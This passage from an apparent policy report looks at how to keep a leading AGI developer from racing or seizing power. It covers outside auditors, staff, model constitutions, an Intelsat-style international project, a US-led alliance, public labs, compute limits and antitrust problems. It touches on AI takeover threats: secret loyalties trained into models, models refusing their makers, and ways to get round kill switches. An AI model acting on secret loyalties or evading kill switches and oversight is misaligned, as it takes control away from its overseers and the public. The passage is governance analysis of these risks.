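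The board could remove that veto, because it only has to consult the Trust before approving changes to the policy. OpenAI's restructuring also shows that leaders and investors can renegotiate a company's structure when it makes raising money harder. Courts and attorneys general can enforce what remains only while the company needs to obey them. If a developer's AI could protect it from the police, the developer could choose whether to obey them or answer to its owners.

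Outside auditors can find faults that a company misses, as the review inside OpenAI did. Under Anthropic's policy, they must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it for their income, which are sensible conditions. But the policy guarantees a full outside review only when a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic does not yet promise to wait for their comments before deciding. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

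An auditor is useful only if somebody else will act on its findings. A company can also choose an undemanding auditor, hide its most dangerous work or end the arrangement. Competitors would be harder to fool, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies' plan to examine each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage. A company that had won the race would have even less reason to sign such a contract.

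Employees often know about misconduct before anyone else. Anthropic says it will share its full risk reports with at least 200 of its employees, let staff report violations anonymously, and protect them from retaliation. It also says it will not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises make it harder for a few executives to hide a dangerous decision.

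Staff can restrain a company by refusing to help, but only while it needs them. In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, saying that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. AI that does the research would weaken employees further, since a chief executive could use more computing power to replace anyone who resigned. Employees may also be reluctant to refuse if they have shares that would make them rich if the company wins. Staff can also use their power to support a chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they brought back the one the board had removed.

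If AI replaces the people who could refuse a ruler's orders, developers could train the AI to refuse them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A ruler who relied on such systems would still need the cooperation of those carrying out his orders, a check that Dean Ball feared AI would remove.

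But Anthropic controls the training. Its leaders could change the constitution, or train a separate model that does not follow it, and a small group might do so secretly. The company plans to keep records of all its important development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, all developers should prevent even their chief executives from getting round the rules on internal use, but it does not promise to do this alone.

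Someone could also seize power with the help of a model that sincerely follows the rule, by dividing the plot into thousands of ordinary tasks or giving the model false information about an emergency. The model has to judge which uses of power are legitimate, and people disagree about that during a real constitutional crisis. If it judges wrongly, its refusal to obey its makers becomes dangerous too. But making a model easier to correct also makes it easier for a bad leader to misuse.

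A model that reliably refused would also limit a well-meaning winner. Claude would presumably have to refuse to break into rival laboratories and delete their models, since no law authorizes a private company to do that. A leader with such an AI could still restrain reckless developers by persuading governments to act, but it would have given up the forceful methods that work fastest.

The winner's leaders can influence all four safeguards, so all four could fail together. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all four would fail less than 1% of the time. But if there were also a 20% chance that the leaders set out to disable all four and succeeded, the chance of losing all four would be about 21%. Adding a fifth safeguard under the same leaders' control would barely change that figure.

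## Arrangements between a single winner and an open race

A check on a developer is more reliable if the developer's leaders cannot remove it. Several proposals therefore give part of the control over AGI to outsiders, such as foreign governments, other laboratories or a regulator with authority over every developer. To satisfy both sides of the dispute, an arrangement has to stop developers from racing and stop the leading developer from taking over.

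| Arrangement | Who decides | What stops a race | What stops a takeover | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project with many licensed sellers | The government behind the project | Nobody else trains the most advanced models | Laws that limit the project | The government ignores its own laws |
| A project that several countries own | Member countries, with just over half the votes for the United States | Members ban rival projects | Votes, kill switches and shared custody of the model | The United States seizes the project, or China stays out and races |
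| A US-led alliance | The US government, after consulting its allies | The newest chips go to the alliance | Allies can object or leave | Allies depend too heavily on the United States to leave |
| A network of public laboratories | Independent nonprofits with common rules | The laboratories share their work and may not seek dominance | Each laboratory's AI can resist the others' | The laboratories share a flaw, or a private company overtakes them |
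| Several companies under a common rule | A regulator or an international body | The same limit binds everyone | No company can pull far ahead | A company cheats unnoticed, or the regulator favours one company |

### One project, many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson suggested that a single project would concentrate power less if many companies could adapt and sell its models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The project could keep the model on its own computers and let users connect to it, or it could send copies to licensed companies and public agencies, which would sell access in their own countries. Belfield compares the copies to reactor fuel that a central uranium plant ships to power stations. Inspectors would check that no licensee passed on its copy or trained dangerous abilities into it.

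Keeping the model in one place gives thieves fewer targets, but it also lets the project cut off any customer. Sellers are more independent if the project sends them copies, but each seller then holds a copy that could be stolen.

Either way, customers can choose a seller based on price and privacy, but all the sellers offer the same underlying model. If the project trained a secret loyalty into that model, every seller would probably pass the loyalty on to customers. The sellers would also have nothing comparable to offer if the project kept its best system for itself.

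A law could require the project to license each new model within six months. If AI's research ability doubled every year, the project's private system would then be at most about 41% more productive than the public one. If it doubled every month, the private system could be 64 times as productive. A legal deadline therefore keeps the gap small only while progress is fairly slow. The government behind the project would also have to enforce the deadline against itself.

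### A project that several countries own

Shared ownership would avoid relying on one government's restraint. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on the example of Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

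Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days of deadlock on matters such as budgets and launches, an extra 8.5% was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that much between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

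Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969. The United States had obtained favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, and it kept its promise. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped American votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. A technological leader gave up control on schedule, which is encouraging. But the United States always needed its partners, because they had to build the ground stations or let Americans build them.

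Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which MacAskill offers as work in progress, adapts this model. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Deploying the AI, releasing its weights or setting its fundamental goals would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others.

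Members would ban the training of frontier (most advanced) models outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would receive cheap access, some of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

MacAskill adds physical checks, which a government could not remove just by changing the law. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decode it. But the model has to be decoded to run, so someone inside a data centre might copy it then.

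The voting rules may have a loophole too. Companies could buy some of the 23% of equity left for later investors, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of it and the treaty did not fix the American share of votes separately, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. That is just over two thirds, so only the founders' separate vote would restrain it on major decisions.

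The timing of the permanent terms is a bigger problem. Like Intelsat's, the first treaty would be temporary, and members would agree on permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's members still needed each other when they renegotiated, but five years after AGI, a country that had got round the kill switches might not need anyone's consent.

To stay well ahead of outsiders, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, in return for the ability to pause for months at the most dangerous stage. Supporters of a single careful company accept the same trade-off, but in this project several governments would share control over the pause and might disagree about when to use it. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not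 as a founder, and if it stayed out and raced, the project could lose the time it had gained. He tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but worries that it would be more bureaucratic than well-regulated private development and would concentrate more power.

### An alliance that absorbs companies in stages

Belfield's proposal leaves more control with the US government. He imagines a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies, similar to the programme that produced the F-35 fighter. Allies helped pay for that aircraft and received contracts and access in return, although the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. The AI partnership would grow in stages:

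1. Governments and companies agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They train one frontier model under strict safety and security standards.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they pay for larger models one generation at a time.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so that private projects join it.
5. The partnership shares information with China and other adversaries to show that it is not preparing an attack.

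A company would be legally free to train its own frontier model, but it couldn't buy enough of the best chips until the partnership had moved on to the next generation.

Moving in stages lets members leave if the pilot goes badly, but it may be too slow. Belfield expected a decision about the next stage every one to two years. Leading AI models have typically been overtaken within weeks, so companies could reach AGI while governments were still assessing the pilot.

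Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, because voting could lead to deadlock. Allies could object or withdraw, which he calls "voice" and "exit". Withdrawal would hurt the project, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. But he concedes that East Asian allies rely on the United States for protection from China. The data centres would also be on American soil under American guard, so an ally that left would lose access to the trained model. Its threat to leave would therefore be weakest after AGI exists, when it might need the threat most.

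Allies could still make abuse harder to hide. The Manhattan Project kept its funding secret from Congress and the vice president, whereas a partnership would have to tell several governments what it was training and when. Belfield argues that an adversary would therefore have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Using his own judgement, he ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding adversarial races and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. He acknowledges that the partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

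### Several public laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. This would keep several projects but remove the commercial reasons for racing. Governments would provide most of the money without controlling the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power, and the rules would forbid anyone to use the AI for military or economic dominance.

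The laboratories would build AI to defend people against rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. They would share discoveries with each other but keep many from the public, so that attackers could not study the defences. If one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have systems at least as capable to use against it. The remaining democracies would also have comparable AI if one of the host countries became a dictatorship.

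This protection fails if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is a premise of the urn argument. Sharing keeps the laboratories about equally advanced, but it also spreads the same methods and possibly the same hidden flaw. It also means a spy in one laboratory could steal the discoveries of all of them. The network could reduce the risk of shared flaws by paying some laboratories to pursue different methods, even if those methods looked less promising.

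The network would not stop private companies from racing, and it would have to keep up with them to be useful. Belfield expected the computers for a frontier model to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. Few governments would pay for five sets, but laboratories that shared one would depend on whoever ran it, which would bring back the single point of failure that Bengio wants to avoid. Bengio also acknowledges that if licences allow only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories may become too powerful.

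*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* makes a less ambitious proposal, which is to keep AGI in private companies but encourage people around the world to own shares in them. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and work within rules set by governments. Foreign shareholders would profit whichever company won, so they would have less reason to fear losing the race. This resembles lowering the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the shares would be worth little if the host government seized the company, and shareholders alone would not make the company slow down.

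### Enforcing a common rule

The remaining option is to keep the companies separate and limit all of them at once. In Gan's model, this greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe without leaving one developer in charge, provided someone could enforce the limit.

Belfield describes how enforcement might work. A developer planning a training run above some threshold, such as 10²⁶ calculations, would notify a regulator and show that the run was acceptably safe. Auditors could look for secret runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with undeclared work might not respond in time. Future chips might be designed so that a large run could not start until several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. Only countries that accepted inspection would receive the chips.

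These methods work because frontier training currently needs huge, visible data centres. Belfield says his proposals would make much less sense if developers found far more efficient algorithms or could spread training over many sites. AI that does AI research might find such algorithms, so a rule on the size of training runs could fail just as self-improvement began. A regulator would then also have to monitor research inside the companies.

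Governments can already delay some models without such a system. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. But delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.

### What companies and governments have agreed

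On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither the companies nor the signatories took on any obligation.

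The letter still showed that many insiders wanted a common limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

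Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where necessary. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei admitted would be much harder.

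Only the promise about evaluators committed Anthropic to do anything. Altman made the same promise and agreed that the industry should pace itself, but did not commit OpenAI to a particular speed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The race would then continue where outsiders could not see it. Fudenberg and Koh found that such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

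Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for discussing AI incidents. The agreement only commits them to talk, but talking could help prevent an accident from becoming a military crisis, and they could eventually use the dialogue to negotiate a limit.

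The White House accord of 29 September did not create a common limit either. It is voluntary and carries no penalties, and a company could follow all its recommendations and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

Companies acted separately in the main steps they took afterward, up to early December, including Anthropic's postponement of a training run. Each company could reverse its decisions without breaking an agreement.

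### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law is one reason the companies have acted separately. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Rival companies that agree to delay their products restrict what customers can buy, much as oil companies would by agreeing to pump less. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Private parties who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

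Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even when it is legal. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what safety work competitors could do together. Felstead lists several forms of cooperation, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing safety methods and computing power, and pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Because a joint pause restricts what each company can release, which most of the other forms do not, it would do the most to slow the race but also carries the greatest legal risk.

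*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how such a pause could work. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work too. Tying the pause to a published test makes it harder to use as a cover for limiting competition, but the legal problem remains if the companies agree with each other to stop.

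Regulators could publish guidance on what they would allow, but this might not protect companies from private lawsuits. Felstead also suggests new legislation based on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. One of those laws already limits the damages registered research ventures can face. Congress could give a safety pause similar protection if the companies published its terms, let it expire after a fixed time and never discussed prices.

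The cleanest remedy is for the government to set the limit itself. Each company would then be obeying a law instead of keeping a promise to its rivals, and American law generally lets competitors campaign together for such a law. The limit would also bind unwilling companies, whereas an antitrust exemption would only allow companies to cooperate if they chose to. Amodei wrote that regulation covering every American frontier company would be the most effective method, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

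### When a common rule becomes a cartel

Critics suspect the leading companies want these rules to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. *The American Conservative* argues that expensive regulations would crush new companies and that limits might suppress openly released models.

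How far the objection holds depends on what the rule limits. Suppose the leader scores 160 on an index of ability, a newcomer scores 150, and both normally gain 14 points a year. The newcomer would need about nine months to reach the leader's present score. A rule that halved everyone's speed would keep the gap at ten points but double the leader's advantage in time, to about 17 months.

Under a ceiling of 165, no company could go higher until regulators accepted better safety methods. The leader could gain only five points, and the newcomer could catch up in just over a year. Customers would have more companies to choose from. Because the leader would be giving up something valuable, its support for a ceiling would be more convincing than support for a speed limit. But several companies might reach the ceiling together and speed up when regulators lifted it, so regulators would have to raise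 it gradually as safety improved.

Unlike a cartel, a safety rule need not raise prices, divide up customers or keep newcomers out. Companies could still compete on the price and quality of permitted models, and smaller developers would not have to comply until they approached the frontier. Belfield's threshold would affect only companies that can afford the largest training runs, and the paperwork would be a small part of the cost of those runs. Openly released models are a harder case, because nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. A ceiling would have to cover them too, but only at the same level of ability as for other models.

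The American Conservative makes a stronger point about who checks compliance. It says that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much income from one company has a reason to please it, though neither claim shows that an evaluation was biased. A public regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all the companies.

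A regulator able to stop any frontier project would have great power. A president could use that power to block companies that opposed him and approve one that promised him loyal AI, so a rule meant to prevent a race would let him choose the winner. Published criteria, appeals to a court and inspectors from more than one country would make this harder, but they would also slow the regulator down, and it might have only weeks to decide if an AI were rapidly improving itself.
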